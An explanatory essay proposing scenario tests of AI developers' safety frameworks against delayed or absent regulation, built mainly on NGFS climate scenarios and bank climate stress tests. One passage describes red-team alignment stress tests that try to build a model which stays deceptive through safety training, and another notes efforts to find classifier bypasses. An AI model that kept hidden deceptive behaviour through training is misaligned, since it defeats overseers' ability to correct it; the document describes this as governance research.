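# Testing AI safety plans against delayed or absent regulation

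## Scenario tests, AI safety plans and the timing of regulation

Scenario testing is a way to work out how well an organisation's plans would work in a specified future. Financial regulators have used it to study what would happen to banks and insurers if governments introduced climate policy late or never went beyond their existing rules. Researchers or regulators could apply the same method to the companies that build advanced AI, though so far that is mostly a proposal. Several of these companies have published plans for handling dangerous models, and some of the plans rely on governments to do part of the work. Scenario tests could examine what happens if a developer wrote its safety plan expecting regulation, but the regulation comes years late or never comes.

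Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already run into this problem. It published its first safety policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) explained that some of the policy's later safeguards would probably be beyond any single company, and that it had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time its models needed them. Its example was preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND had described its strictest security standard as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly", and it rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Slow regulation was only one of its reasons, since the company had also found its own danger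 thresholds harder to interpret than it expected. Still, testing the 2023 plan against a future without government help might have revealed the difficulty sooner.

### Scenarios

A scenario is a consistent description of a possible future, used to explore consequences rather than to forecast. A description in which Congress abolishes a testing agency but the agency keeps inspecting every new model contradicts itself, so it is not useful.

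Forecasters assign probabilities to events, and might put the chance of a US law requiring AI testing by 2029 at 40%. Someone using a scenario assumes that no such law has passed by 2029 and traces what follows, which can be worth doing even if that outcome is unlikely. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst changes one input, such as a delay of three years instead of two, holds the rest fixed and measures how much the result changes. In a scenario, other things change too. During the extra year, rivals release models, capabilities improve, and a government that has waited too long may legislate in a hurry. A worst case sets every input to its bad extreme at once. This can set an upper limit on the possible loss, but almost any plan fails under those conditions, so it does little to show which part of the plan to repair.

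Scenario analysis usually starts with a few driving forces, meaning the events or trends that matter most, and combines them in every consistent way. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques from other industries, give an example from the energy industry. Natural gas development goes either well or badly, and the government either intervenes heavily or leaves the industry alone, which makes four scenarios. Participants write a story for each, then discuss the risks it creates and how they would respond. Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that scenarios built this way come true, and that the method gives no guidance on which forces to pick. The results therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

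### Stress tests

A stress test is an exercise to work out how an organisation would fare in a specified adverse scenario. Van Loo's *Stress Testing Governance*, a 2022 law review article, traces the idea to sixteenth-century engineering checks on whether a structure would break in a storm, an earthquake or a flood. The article likens modelling the chance of a pandemic or a market crash to analysing a heart patient's blood, since both give useful information about risk. A stress test is meant to show how an organisation copes, much as putting the patient on a treadmill and turning up the speed shows how the body copes. Van Loo concedes that the border with scenario planning is blurred, and that organisations often ignore the results of stress tests. In 2019, hundreds of US officials role-played their response to a deadly pandemic and found critical shortcomings, but the country was still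 badly prepared for COVID-19 the next year.

Regulators hardly used stress tests on banks before the financial crisis of 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced them as an emergency measure in early 2009, a few months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Judge describes a typical test in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The regulator supplies a scenario, such as a deep recession with rising unemployment and falling asset prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator's model estimates how much capital the bank would have left. Capital here means the equity funding that absorbs a bank's losses. A bank that would have too little left usually has to build up its capital by holding back dividends and share buybacks.

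Judge attributes much of the first test's credibility to public money. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise enough from investors. This left regulators free to report bad results. According to a speech in InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), having public funds at stake also made the test's rigour and openness doubly important. AI has no such backstop. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes bank-style safety buffers for AI, notes that central banks can flood a failing financial system with cash, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread.

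In bank tests of this sort, the regulator sets a minimum in advance, and a bank that falls below it fails and has to act. A pass can mislead if the scenario is too mild. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big US mortgage companies, passed their regulator's stress test before 2008 and then needed a public rescue after house prices fell further than the test had assumed. An exploratory test has no minimum, and nobody has to raise capital because of the results. It is meant to show where losses would fall and how managers would respond. Most central bank climate tests have been exploratory.

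A test of an AI developer would probably have to be exploratory too, at least at first. Developers have no agreed measure of safety equivalent to a bank's capital ratio, and Mehta accepts that AI capability has no accounting identity to audit. There is also little history to draw on. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* points out that even bank tests struggle with cyber events and novel financial products, because the models depend on past data.

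The climate tests divide losses into two kinds. Transition risk is financial loss caused by the move to a low-carbon economy, including loss from new policy. For example, a bank's loan to a coal-fired power station may go bad because a carbon tax makes the station unprofitable. Physical risk is financial loss caused by the changing climate, as when repeated flooding wipes out the value of the houses behind a bank's mortgages. If governments wait, emissions keep rising and physical losses grow, and if they then act in a hurry, the transition losses arrive all at once. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that explore this trade-off. Late AI regulation could cause harm in two similar ways, through harm done while no law requires safeguards and through the cost of abrupt rules afterwards. The comparison is loose,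 though, because a leading developer's own model may cause the damage, whereas a single bank has very little effect on the climate it is tested against.

### Safety frameworks

Most of these plans are safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's was the first. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from GovAI, an AI governance research centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and AI systems that act autonomously. Developers began writing them voluntarily, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require something similar.

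Frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. For models at that level, the company plans to run classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. It exempts only trusted users, and it keeps searching for ways people could bypass the classifiers, partly by paying outsiders who find flaws. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found that frameworks also include conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer cannot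 manage the risk.

Timing is hard to test because nobody can reliably date when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. It then backed a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Outsiders can also read the same evidence differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. A range of dates for the crossing is therefore safer in a scenario than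 a single date, which would hide this uncertainty.

### One rule, three futures

A rule requiring outside testing makes a convenient small case. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for such legislation at the end of November. So the rule is still a proposal at the US federal level, and a developer could easily build it into a plan too early.

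In a hypothetical case, a developer writes its plan in December 2026 and expects the rule to take effect in January 2028. It pays for its own internal tests and relies on the law for external ones. In mid-2028 it releases a model that crosses the biological threshold described above.

In a delayed-policy scenario, current rules continue for a set period and then much stricter ones take effect. Suppose Congress acts three years late and the rule takes effect in January 2031. Only the developer tests the 2028 model before release, and the same is true of its successors for the next two and a half years. The developer must then find qualified testers at the same time as all its rivals, perhaps for models that customers already depend on. The plan has to work during both the delay and the rush for testers at the end of it.

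A current-policy scenario is a future in which only the rules already in force at a stated cut-off date continue to apply. In this scenario, Congress never passes the testing rule. The developer must still publish a safety framework under existing laws, but no law ever requires outside testing. Since the developer cannot rely on a future rule, it can pay for outside tests itself, limit what it releases, or accept that outside testing will never happen.

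If Congress instead passes the rule on time but no agency enforces it, the case belongs to an absent-governance scenario, in which rules are missing, repealed or unenforced and governance is weaker than under current policy. There may be no more outside tests than if the law did not exist, and the situation is worse in one respect, because customers and the public may believe that somebody is checking. A developer that obeys also takes on a burden that its rivals can avoid. If the disclosure laws already in force also go unenforced, scrutiny falls below today's level. Repeal could have the same effect. Mehta cites one precedent, the revocation of Executive Order 14110 (the US government's 2023 order on AI safety), as a reason not to base a safety regime on a single executive instrument.

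### What has been done so far

AI researchers already use the phrase "stress test" for a different kind of test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In its alignment stress tests, a red team (a group assigned to attack the plan) tries to show that an assumption in an alignment plan is false. Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. If a plan relies on training to remove deceptive behaviour, for example, the red team might try to build a model that stays deceptive through the training. This experiment tests a technical argument, so a plan could pass it while depending entirely on a law that is never enacted. Shah and colleagues leave governance outside the paper's scope, though they call it at least as important as the technical work. They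 also acknowledge that one company's safeguards achieve less if an attacker can switch to a less careful company's model, and a policy-delay test would examine that dependence on other companies.

Koessler and Schuett had already recommended scenario analysis. It was one of ten risk assessment techniques they selected, from more than 100, for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They suggested combining trends, including the approach regulators take, into scenarios covering periods from the next few months to several years. They thought the companies probably already built scenarios to inform business decisions, and urged them to do the same for catastrophic risk.

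Nobody seems to have published the results of testing a developer's safety plan against scenarios in which regulation is late or missing. Two web searches and one search of preprints from June 2025 onward, repeated in December 2026, found no completed test of this kind. These modest searches would miss any tests done privately within companies, where Koessler and Schuett would expect to find such work, and could miss a test that went by another name.

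Several works come close to testing AI safety plans against delayed or absent regulation. Mehta plans exercises in which AI companies and government would respond to an insider theft, a compromised supply chain or a sudden jump in capability across several laboratories, but the paper reports no experiments. ARI, a US policy group, follows an invented company called Unicorn as it files its first safety framework under a working federal law, whereas a policy-delay test would assume that the law is late or missing. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives another invented developer, Magma, a rough playbook meant to be useful across many scenarios, but does not test it against a set of dated policy futures. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines closely what one real framework obliges its developer to do, and concludes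 that the public cannot reliably depend on developers to regulate themselves. That conclusion bears directly on a future without regulation, but the study analyses the framework's wording and does not follow the developer through years in which regulation fails to arrive.

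## How climate scenarios model current policy and delayed policy

Most climate tests of banks and insurers draw on scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS). Eight institutions founded the network in 2017, and it now has around 150 members, according to Talbot's 2026 Bank of England speech, *Measure, Model, Tackle, Tailor*. The network has published five sets of long-term scenarios since 2020. The fifth, Phase V, came out in November 2024 and runs to the end of the century. Its technical documentation (NGFS, 2024) cites a 2022 survey of 53 financial authorities that had run, started or planned a climate exercise, the vast majority of which relied on the network's scenarios.

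The NGFS's Phase V set has seven scenarios, including Current Policies and Delayed Transition. The NGFS does not assign them probabilities. In its published answers to users' questions, it argues that the climate, future policy, geopolitics and technology are too uncertain, and that probabilities would give a false sense of certainty.

### Transition risk against physical risk

The NGFS places its scenarios on a grid by transition risk and physical risk. In the orderly quadrant, governments introduce ambitious policies early and tighten them gradually, which keeps both risks fairly low. In the disorderly quadrant, governments act late, or countries and industries move at different speeds. Warming stays limited, but carbon prices may have to rise sharply, so transition risk is high. The "hot house world" quadrant has low transition risk because governments require little of firms, and high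 physical risk because climate change causes severe damage. In the "too little, too late" quadrant, both risks are high because the transition is late and uncoordinated and fails to prevent the damage.

The grid is useful to a bank because different loans default in different quadrants, with coal loans defaulting in a disorderly transition and flood-plain mortgages in a hot house world.

The table defines five scenarios. The definitions come from the technical documentation and the modelling teams' *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025).

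| Scenario | Quadrant | Policy until 2030 | Policy after 2030 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Hot house world | Only policies in force by March 2024 | The same policies, never strengthened | 3.0°C |
| Nationally Determined Contributions | Hot house world | Current policies plus all pledges for 2030 | A comparable level of ambition | 2.3°C |
| Delayed Transition | Disorderly | Only policies in force by March 2024 | Strong policies that keep warming below 2°C | 1.7°C |
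| Fragmented World | Too little, too late | Only policies in force by March 2024 | Countries with net-zero targets achieve 80% of them, and the rest keep current policies | 2.4°C |
| Net Zero 2050 | Orderly | Strict policies from the start | Global net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero around 2050 | 1.4°C, after a peak of 1.7°C |

Nationally determined contributions are the pledges that countries submit under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The scenario named after them includes all pledges published by the end of March 2024, including conditional pledges and those not yet backed by law. Net Zero 2050 has a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. The remaining two scenarios are orderly. Below 2°C tightens policy gradually, and Low Demand adds large changes in how people use energy.

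### What counts as a current policy

In Phase V of the NGFS scenarios, a current policy is a national climate policy that a government had legislated and backed with instruments by March 2024. A law repealed in 2025 still counts, because the modellers assume that existing policies stay in place until 2100. Ju and colleagues state that the scenarios exclude policy backsliding. The set therefore has no equivalent of an absent-governance scenario, and Current Policies is the scenario with the weakest climate policy.

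Even with a firm date, the modellers have to turn thousands of pages of law into numbers, and they can represent only some of the policies in the database they use. They often use stand-ins, so an efficiency standard may appear as a general fall in energy use. Two of the modelling teams estimate how far a country's policies would cut emissions, then impose a carbon price that produces the same cut. The third puts targets for the energy system directly into its model.

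These choices affect the results. All three teams model the same European policies under Current Policies, but one projects a faster fall in EU emissions than the other two. A current-policy scenario therefore depends partly on the modellers' judgement about what existing rules will achieve.

### From a policy to an economic loss

The NGFS links several models because no single one covers everything from climate laws to house prices. The modellers start with assumptions about policy and the wider world. Nearly all the scenarios share one "middle-of-the-road" projection, in which the world's population reaches 9.5 billion in 2050 and its economy grows from $112 trillion in 2015 to $281 trillion in 2050. Keeping these figures the same makes it easier to attribute differences between scenarios to policy.

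The assumptions go into three integrated assessment models, REMIND-MAgPIE, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM and GCAM, which represent the economy, energy, land use and the climate together. Each starts from the demand for goods and services such as transport, heating and food, and calculates which technologies would meet it at low cost. The models track when power stations were built, because a coal plant that opened last year has decades of use left and is expensive to close early. They also track competition for land, since land used for fuel crops cannot also be forest.

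Climate scenarios represent policy mainly through a shadow carbon price, which is the cost of cutting the last tonne of emissions needed to meet the scenario's target. The modellers try a path of prices over time and adjust it until emissions meet the target. A higher price makes coal power more expensive, for instance, so coal plants in the model close sooner and more wind farms are built. The price measures how strict policy has to be overall. It is not a forecast of any actual carbon tax, since a government could achieve the same cut through bans or subsidies.

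The resulting emissions go into MAGICC, a simplified climate model that divides the Earth into four boxes, land and ocean in each hemisphere. It estimates how far temperatures would rise, with a range of uncertainty. An equation called a damage function then converts the changes in climate into long-run losses of economic output. Separate calculations estimate the harm from droughts, heatwaves, tropical cyclones and river floods.

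The last model, NiGEM, covers the world economy and links countries through trade and financial markets. It takes energy use and carbon revenues from the earlier models, along with the physical damage, and produces figures such as unemployment, inflation, interest rates and house prices. A bank needs these to estimate how many of its borrowers would default. NiGEM's results are differences from a hypothetical baseline with no climate damage and no transition. A 7% loss in 2050 means that output is 7% below that baseline, though in every scenario the economy is still larger than it is today.

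Information mostly flows one way along this chain. The main versions of the scenarios calculate physical damage after the energy models have finished, so in the Current Policies scenario, an energy company in the hot 2080s invests as though the heat cost it nothing. In a special version of REMIND-MAgPIE, planning does take the damage into account.

Using three energy models gives users some idea of how much the results depend on the choice of model. NGFS (2024) also treats the spread between the models' results as a measure of confidence. That seems too generous, because the three teams use the same population forecast and policy storylines. If those are wrong, the results can agree and still be misleading.

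### How the models represent late policy

In Delayed Transition, countries keep their implemented policies until 2030. Annual emissions do not fall before then, and fossil fuel use recovers. The modellers then impose a carbon price high enough to keep warming below 2°C. Countries with net-zero targets achieve 80% of them. The scenario makes only limited use of technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so countries cannot plan to emit freely now and remove the carbon dioxide much later.

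The result depends heavily on what firms know before 2030. Suppose that in 2027 a power company is choosing between a coal plant that would run for 40 years and a slightly more expensive wind farm. If it knew that carbon would become very expensive after 2030, it would build the wind farm. Other companies would do the same, and delay would look cheap because much of the transition would have happened before the strict policy arrived.

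A surprise policy is difficult to represent in two of the models, REMIND-MAgPIE and MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, because they normally assume perfect foresight, which means that everyone in the model knows the whole future path of carbon prices when they invest. The modellers therefore calculate the periods before and after 2030 separately. In the first calculation, firms expect present policies to continue, and the power company may well build its coal plant. In the second, the strict policy is in force and the company still has whatever it built.

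GCAM has limited foresight, so its investors assume that today's carbon price will last for the life of whatever they build. Like firms in the other two models, they do not anticipate the 2030 policy. Once it arrives, firms in those two models, which have perfect foresight, know every later price and can plan around it. GCAM's investors still expect the current price to last, so each further rise surprises them.

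Real firms would probably fall in between. Some would expect stricter rules before 2030 and hold back from building coal plants, which would soften the shock. After 2030, few would know carbon prices decades ahead. The NGFS acknowledges that perfect foresight makes its carbon prices too low, but says other simplifications push them up, such as the assumption that the economy has no idle workers or machinery, so the overall direction of the error is unclear.

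In NiGEM, the modellers also account for the loss of business confidence after an abrupt change in climate policy. They raise the investment premium, which is added to the return a business needs before an investment is worthwhile, by one percentage point in 2031 and 2032. A factory that had to earn 7% a year before the policy change would have to earn 8% during those two years, so some firms would cancel or postpone their plans. The modellers chose the size and length of this shock themselves rather than deriving them from the rest of the chain. They also publish results without it so that users can see how much difference it makes.

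Subtracting the losses in Net Zero 2050 from those in Delayed Transition does not isolate the cost of waiting, because the two scenarios also differ in their temperature targets and in how governments use carbon tax revenue. In the orderly scenarios, governments put half of it into public investment and half into paying off debt, whereas in the others they return it all through tax cuts. The NGFS says that its estimates of economic output depend heavily on such fiscal choices, because public investment offsets some of the cost of the transition.

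The Below 2°C scenario is a better comparison for Delayed Transition. The two have similar temperature goals, and countries achieve 80% of their net-zero targets in both, but in Below 2°C they start tightening policy at once. The difference in tax revenue remains, so this pair does not isolate the effect of timing either. A cleaner experiment would change only the year in which the policy starts.

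### The arithmetic of delay

A simple calculation shows why waiting can make the later transition abrupt. Warming depends roughly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so any temperature limit implies a carbon budget, the total they can still emit. Suppose the world emits 40 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) a year and has 800 left in its budget. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they average 20 gigatonnes a year, so the budget lasts 800 ÷ 20 = 40 years and emissions have to fall by 1 gigatonne each year.

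Now suppose that governments wait ten years, with emissions steady at 40 gigatonnes a year. That uses 400 gigatonnes of the budget and leaves 400. Emissions still average 20 gigatonnes a year on the way down, so they must fall to zero in 400 ÷ 20 = 20 years. That is a cut of 2 gigatonnes a year, twice the earlier pace. The world also has to reach zero sooner, 30 years from now instead of 40, because it used so much of the budget at the start.

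If *E* is annual emissions, *B* the budget and *d* the delay in years, the time left for the cut is 2(*B* − *Ed*) ÷ *E*. With the numbers above, this is 40 − 2*d* years, so each year of delay shortens the time left by two years.

| Delay | Budget left | Time for the cut | Required fall each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 gigatonnes | 40 years | 1 gigatonne |
| 5 years | 600 gigatonnes | 30 years | 1.3 gigatonnes |
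| 10 years | 400 gigatonnes | 20 years | 2 gigatonnes |
| 15 years | 200 gigatonnes | 10 years | 4 gigatonnes |

The first ten years of delay add 1 gigatonne to the required annual cut, and the next five add 2 more. After 20 years the budget is used up, and only an immediate stop to emissions would meet the target. NGFS (2024) likewise concludes in its presentation of Phase V that the adjustment grows disproportionately if governments delay.

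Successive sets of scenarios already show some of this effect. In its overview of Phase V, NGFS (2024) estimated that reaching net zero by 2050 would require a carbon price of around $300 a tonne by 2035, about $50 more than in Phase IV, published a year earlier. The network attributed the increase to slow progress in cutting emissions while the targets stayed the same.

The straight line is a simplification, and scientists do not know the true budget exactly. Countries could also exceed it for a time and then remove carbon dioxide from the air, as in Net Zero 2050, where warming peaks at 1.7°C before falling to 1.4°C. The doubling depends mainly on the total being fixed. If each year's emissions did harm only in that year, ten years of delay would mean ten more years of harm, but governments could still take 40 years to make the cut. It is not at all clear that AI has anything like a carbon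 budget.

### The short-term scenarios

The long-term scenarios don't capture sudden shocks well. Their energy models move in steps of about five to ten years and assume that markets are in balance, so they miss temporary price spikes. Economic growth in the scenarios stays fairly smooth even as whole industries change after 2030. Banks can fail within months, and their managers seldom plan as far ahead as the 2080s. OMFIF's *Assessing the immediate climate financial risks in NGFS' short-term scenarios* (2025), a commentary from a think tank for central banks, argues that measuring climate risk has become a near-term necessity.

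In May 2025, the NGFS released four scenarios that run only to 2030. ESG Today's *NGFS Releases its First Short Term Climate Scenarios* describes their purpose as helping central banks and supervisors study the near-term effects of climate change and climate policy on financial stability. They are:

- Highway to Paris, in which governments begin an orderly transition straight away and put carbon tax revenue into green investment.
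- Sudden Wake-Up Call, in which governments put off action until 2027 and then change course abruptly, catching businesses and investors unprepared.
- Diverging Realities, in which richer countries press on with the transition while extreme weather hits the rest of the world and disrupts the supply of materials that the transition needs.
- Disasters and Policy Stagnation, in which severe weather strikes in 2026 and 2027 and climate policy goes no further than it does today.

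Sudden Wake-Up Call is the scenario closest to Delayed Transition. According to Sustainability Online's *NGFS explores short-term climate scenarios for financial policymakers*, postponing policy until 2027 costs the world economy 1.3% of output by 2030, compared with 0.4% in Highway to Paris. Waiting only a few years roughly triples the loss, all of which falls within a period that a bank's managers already plan for.

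However, a five-year horizon is too short to show the main benefit of climate policy. According to Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, the documentation for these scenarios says that the transition has little or no effect on physical risk within five years, because today's climate is the result of past emissions. Carbon Tracker accepts this for carbon dioxide but objects that it is less true of some other gases, notably methane. The NGFS had given the same reason for making its original scenarios so long, since a scenario of a few years would count the costs of climate action and leave out most of the benefits. The short-term scenarios can fairly compare an early policy with a late one, but they can't show whether either is better than doing nothing. A bank that used them for that purpose would underestimate the cost of inaction.

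### The retracted damage estimate

The damage function has turned out to be the weakest part of the long-term chain. Under Phase IV, estimated losses in 2050 ranged from 2% of world output in Net Zero 2050 to 5% in Current Policies. A year later, Phase V raised the range to 7–15%. Most of the increase came from a new damage function, which the NGFS took from a paper by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz published in *Nature* in April 2024.

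The three researchers, all at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), compared past weather with economic growth in 1,660 regions of 83 countries. The previous function used only average temperature, and theirs added day-to-day temperature variation, total rainfall, the number of wet days and extreme daily rain. It also let the effects of a climate shock persist for up to ten years. This last change raised the losses the most, because an economy loses far more from a bad year if it takes a decade to recover instead of one year.

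*Nature* published two critiques of the paper in August 2025, and the researchers revised their analysis the same month. They retracted the paper in December, as PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced. They told Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks scientific corrections, that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected both the economic data and their method. *Nature* judged the changes too large for an ordinary correction. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reported that the amended results showed a smaller economic impact than the original.

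In a statement from its press office, PIK (2025) replied that the main qualitative conclusions survive the revision and agree with the wider literature, including that climate change does substantial economic harm, which outweighs the cost of ambitious climate policy. *Climate economics isn’t broken*, from the EDHEC Climate Institute, similarly argues that disagreement over the true figure does not negate the threat. The NGFS at first told users that the revision had limited effects on the results, but by November 2025 it had put a warning at the front of its guidance.

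The effect of the retraction depends on which results a bank used. The energy pathways and shadow carbon prices in the main scenarios do not rely on the retracted paper, and neither do the short-term scenarios. The sudden policy change in Delayed Transition is therefore unaffected. The retraction casts doubt on every physical-loss figure that uses the new function and every total that combines physical and transition losses.

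Those totals support the claim that inaction costs more than action. Current Policies adds almost no transition cost, so it would look like the cheapest scenario if physical damage were left out. Phase IV gave the same ranking with the older damage function, which is somewhat reassuring. But the NGFS has said that its earlier sets used more pessimistic assumptions and applied them inconsistently across scenarios, so the size of the gap was never very certain. The ranking is probably right, since much other research supports it, but the 15% figure is too uncertain to use for setting a bank's capital.

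### The trouble with "business as usual"

A second dispute is about what happens if governments adopt no new climate policies. Every few years, climate modelling groups run a coordinated set of simulations of the future (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The latest round is the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, or CMIP7. Earlier rounds included a pathway of very high emissions, known first as RCP8.5 and later as SSP5-8.5. Many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were where the world was heading without further climate policy.

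In 2026, van Vuuren and colleagues, the team that designed the CMIP7 scenarios, judged emissions that high to be implausible because renewable energy had become much cheaper and governments had introduced climate policies that the old pathway left out. IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a summary from a consortium of modelling teams, confirms that the new highest scenario has lower emissions this century than its predecessors. The new lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout.

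The old label was a serious mistake for scenario testing. A bank that took the extreme pathway for the world's present course would have overestimated both its losses from inaction and how much new policy could reduce them. The pathway was still legitimate for studying extremes. IAMC notes that warming could exceed 4°C by 2100 even in the new high scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than scientists expect. A test of extreme physical damage could reasonably include that outcome, as long as nobody presents it as the result of present policy.

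The NGFS largely avoids this problem because its Current Policies scenario reaches 3.0°C and was never the extreme pathway. Other estimates are similar. Lane (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, put warming under current policies at around 2.8°C by 2100 in the speech *Climate change and monetary policy*.

But a current-policy scenario still goes out of date. RCP8.5 became too pessimistic as policy and technology improved, and Current Policies could become too optimistic if governments repeal laws that it assumes will last. In July 2026, the NGFS said in its strategy for 2026 and 2027 that the transition was losing momentum in several jurisdictions. Unlike the phrase "business as usual", a cut-off date at least lets users see which changes the scenario has missed.

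The remedy is to update the scenarios regularly. NGFS (2025) said in November 2025 that it would release Phase VI in 2026, with new climate and economic data. Phase VI does not seem to be out yet. It was not on the NGFS list of publications in late October 2026, and two news searches in early December found no sign of a release. Banks that use the latest long-term scenarios are still relying on policies from March 2024.

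## What climate tests of banks and insurers found

Between 2021 and 2023, supervisors in Australia, the UK, the euro area and the US ran climate tests on their largest banks, and the UK test covered insurers too. The Australian test is the most relevant to late or absent policy because it compared only two NGFS scenarios, Delayed Transition and Current Policies.

### Australia

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, asked the five largest (ANZ, Commonwealth Bank, Macquarie, NAB and Westpac) to estimate their loan losses up to 2050. APRA's *Climate Vulnerability Assessment Results* (2022) covers their mortgages and business loans, which make up about three quarters of their lending in Australia.

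The banks disagreed about how much they would lose on mortgages because of physical damage. Two projected substantial losses from hazards such as floods, fires and cyclones, with loss rates of up to double the historical average by 2030 and up to triple by 2050. Another expected minimal losses, and one could not attribute any losses to physical risk in either scenario. Projected losses were slightly higher under Current Policies than under Delayed Transition, mostly after 2030, when temperatures in the two scenarios diverge. Several banks told APRA that even a 30-year horizon was too short, because they expected the worst damage towards the end of the century.

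Transition risk can also reach mortgages. If a coal mine closes, people in the surrounding towns may lose their jobs and stop paying their home loans. All five banks modelled eight regions in common, most of which APRA chose because they were likely to suffer in this way. Mortgage losses there barely rose under Current Policies but reached about six times the long-run average under Delayed Transition. Most of that increase came in the five years to 2035, straight after the change in policy. The banks could easily absorb these losses because the regions account for only about 2% of their lending, but that is little guide to how the regions themselves would cope.

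Losses on business loans rose substantially in both scenarios and were higher under Delayed Transition than under Current Policies. Most of the increase under Delayed Transition came from mining, manufacturing and transport, which together make up a fifth of the business loans tested. Losses on farm loans were much higher under Current Policies but showed no material increase under Delayed Transition.

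Each bank also studied 25 of its large corporate customers individually. By 2050, about 6% of these customers had defaulted under Delayed Transition, all of them in industries that depend on fossil fuels. None had defaulted under Current Policies, but that result is weak because only one of the five banks tried to quantify physical damage to customers outside farming. The others mostly assumed that insurance or good preparation would protect these customers. Delay therefore looks worse than inaction here partly because the banks left out much of the damage that inaction would cause.

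APRA concluded that the losses were unlikely to put the banks under severe stress unless the economy also deteriorated badly, but could leave the banks weaker in a later downturn. It did not design the exercise to test whether the banks had enough capital or to set their capital requirements.

### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England launched a larger exercise in June 2021, with seven banks and building societies and a group of life and general insurers. The Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) compares three 30-year scenarios adapted from the NGFS set:

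- Early Action, in which the carbon price in the UK and the EU climbs steadily from about $30 a tonne at the end of 2020 to almost $900 in 2050.
- Late Action, in which the price stays at $30 until 2030 and then rises steeply to more than $1,000 in 2050. The UK goes into a short recession and unemployment reaches 8.5%.
- No Additional Action, in which governments adopt no new climate policies and the world is 3.3°C warmer by 2050 than before industrialisation.

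Global carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero by about 2050 in both of the first two scenarios, so comparing them nearly isolates the cost of starting late.

The banks projected climate-related credit losses, meaning losses on loans that borrowers fail to repay, 30% higher under Late Action than under Early Action. Late Action more than doubled their loss rates, adding about £110 billion over the 30 years to what they would have lost in a world without climate risks. Only part of that amount is due to the delay, because an early transition also causes losses. Dividing £110 billion by 1.3 gives roughly £85 billion for Early Action, so the ten-year delay accounts for only about £25 billion.

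The timing of the losses may matter more than their total. About 40% of the Late Action losses, or some £44 billion, fell in the first five years of the transition. Banks can cover losses out of profits if they come slowly, but losses that come close together can reduce their capital. Total losses on loans to companies were similar in the two transition scenarios, but they came closer together under Late Action. Mortgage losses were fairly low under Early Action and much higher under Late Action, because the recession put people out of work and pushed house prices down. The 30% gap therefore depends a good deal on how deep a recession the Bank assumed.

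Insurers did worst under No Additional Action, where their investments lost 15% of their value, compared with 11% under Late Action and 8% under Early Action. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so by 2050 they had already fallen in anticipation of further warming, whereas the banks counted a loss only when a borrower failed to pay. Life insurers' investment losses under No Additional Action came to about £200 billion. Policyholders or special features of the insurers' accounts would absorb around 90% of that, leaving shareholders to bear only a small part. An insurer can therefore do well in a test while its customers lose heavily. A test of an AI developer that counted only the company's own losses would have the same flaw, and it would probably be worse, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

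### Moving later damage into the test

In the No Additional Action scenario, most of the damage from unchecked warming would come after the test's 30-year window ended in 2050. If the Bank of England had used the climate it expected in 2050, the losses from doing nothing would have looked small. It therefore moved conditions that could occur between 2050 and 2080 into the window. It also chose a temperature path at the 90th percentile of the projections, so only one projection in ten was hotter.

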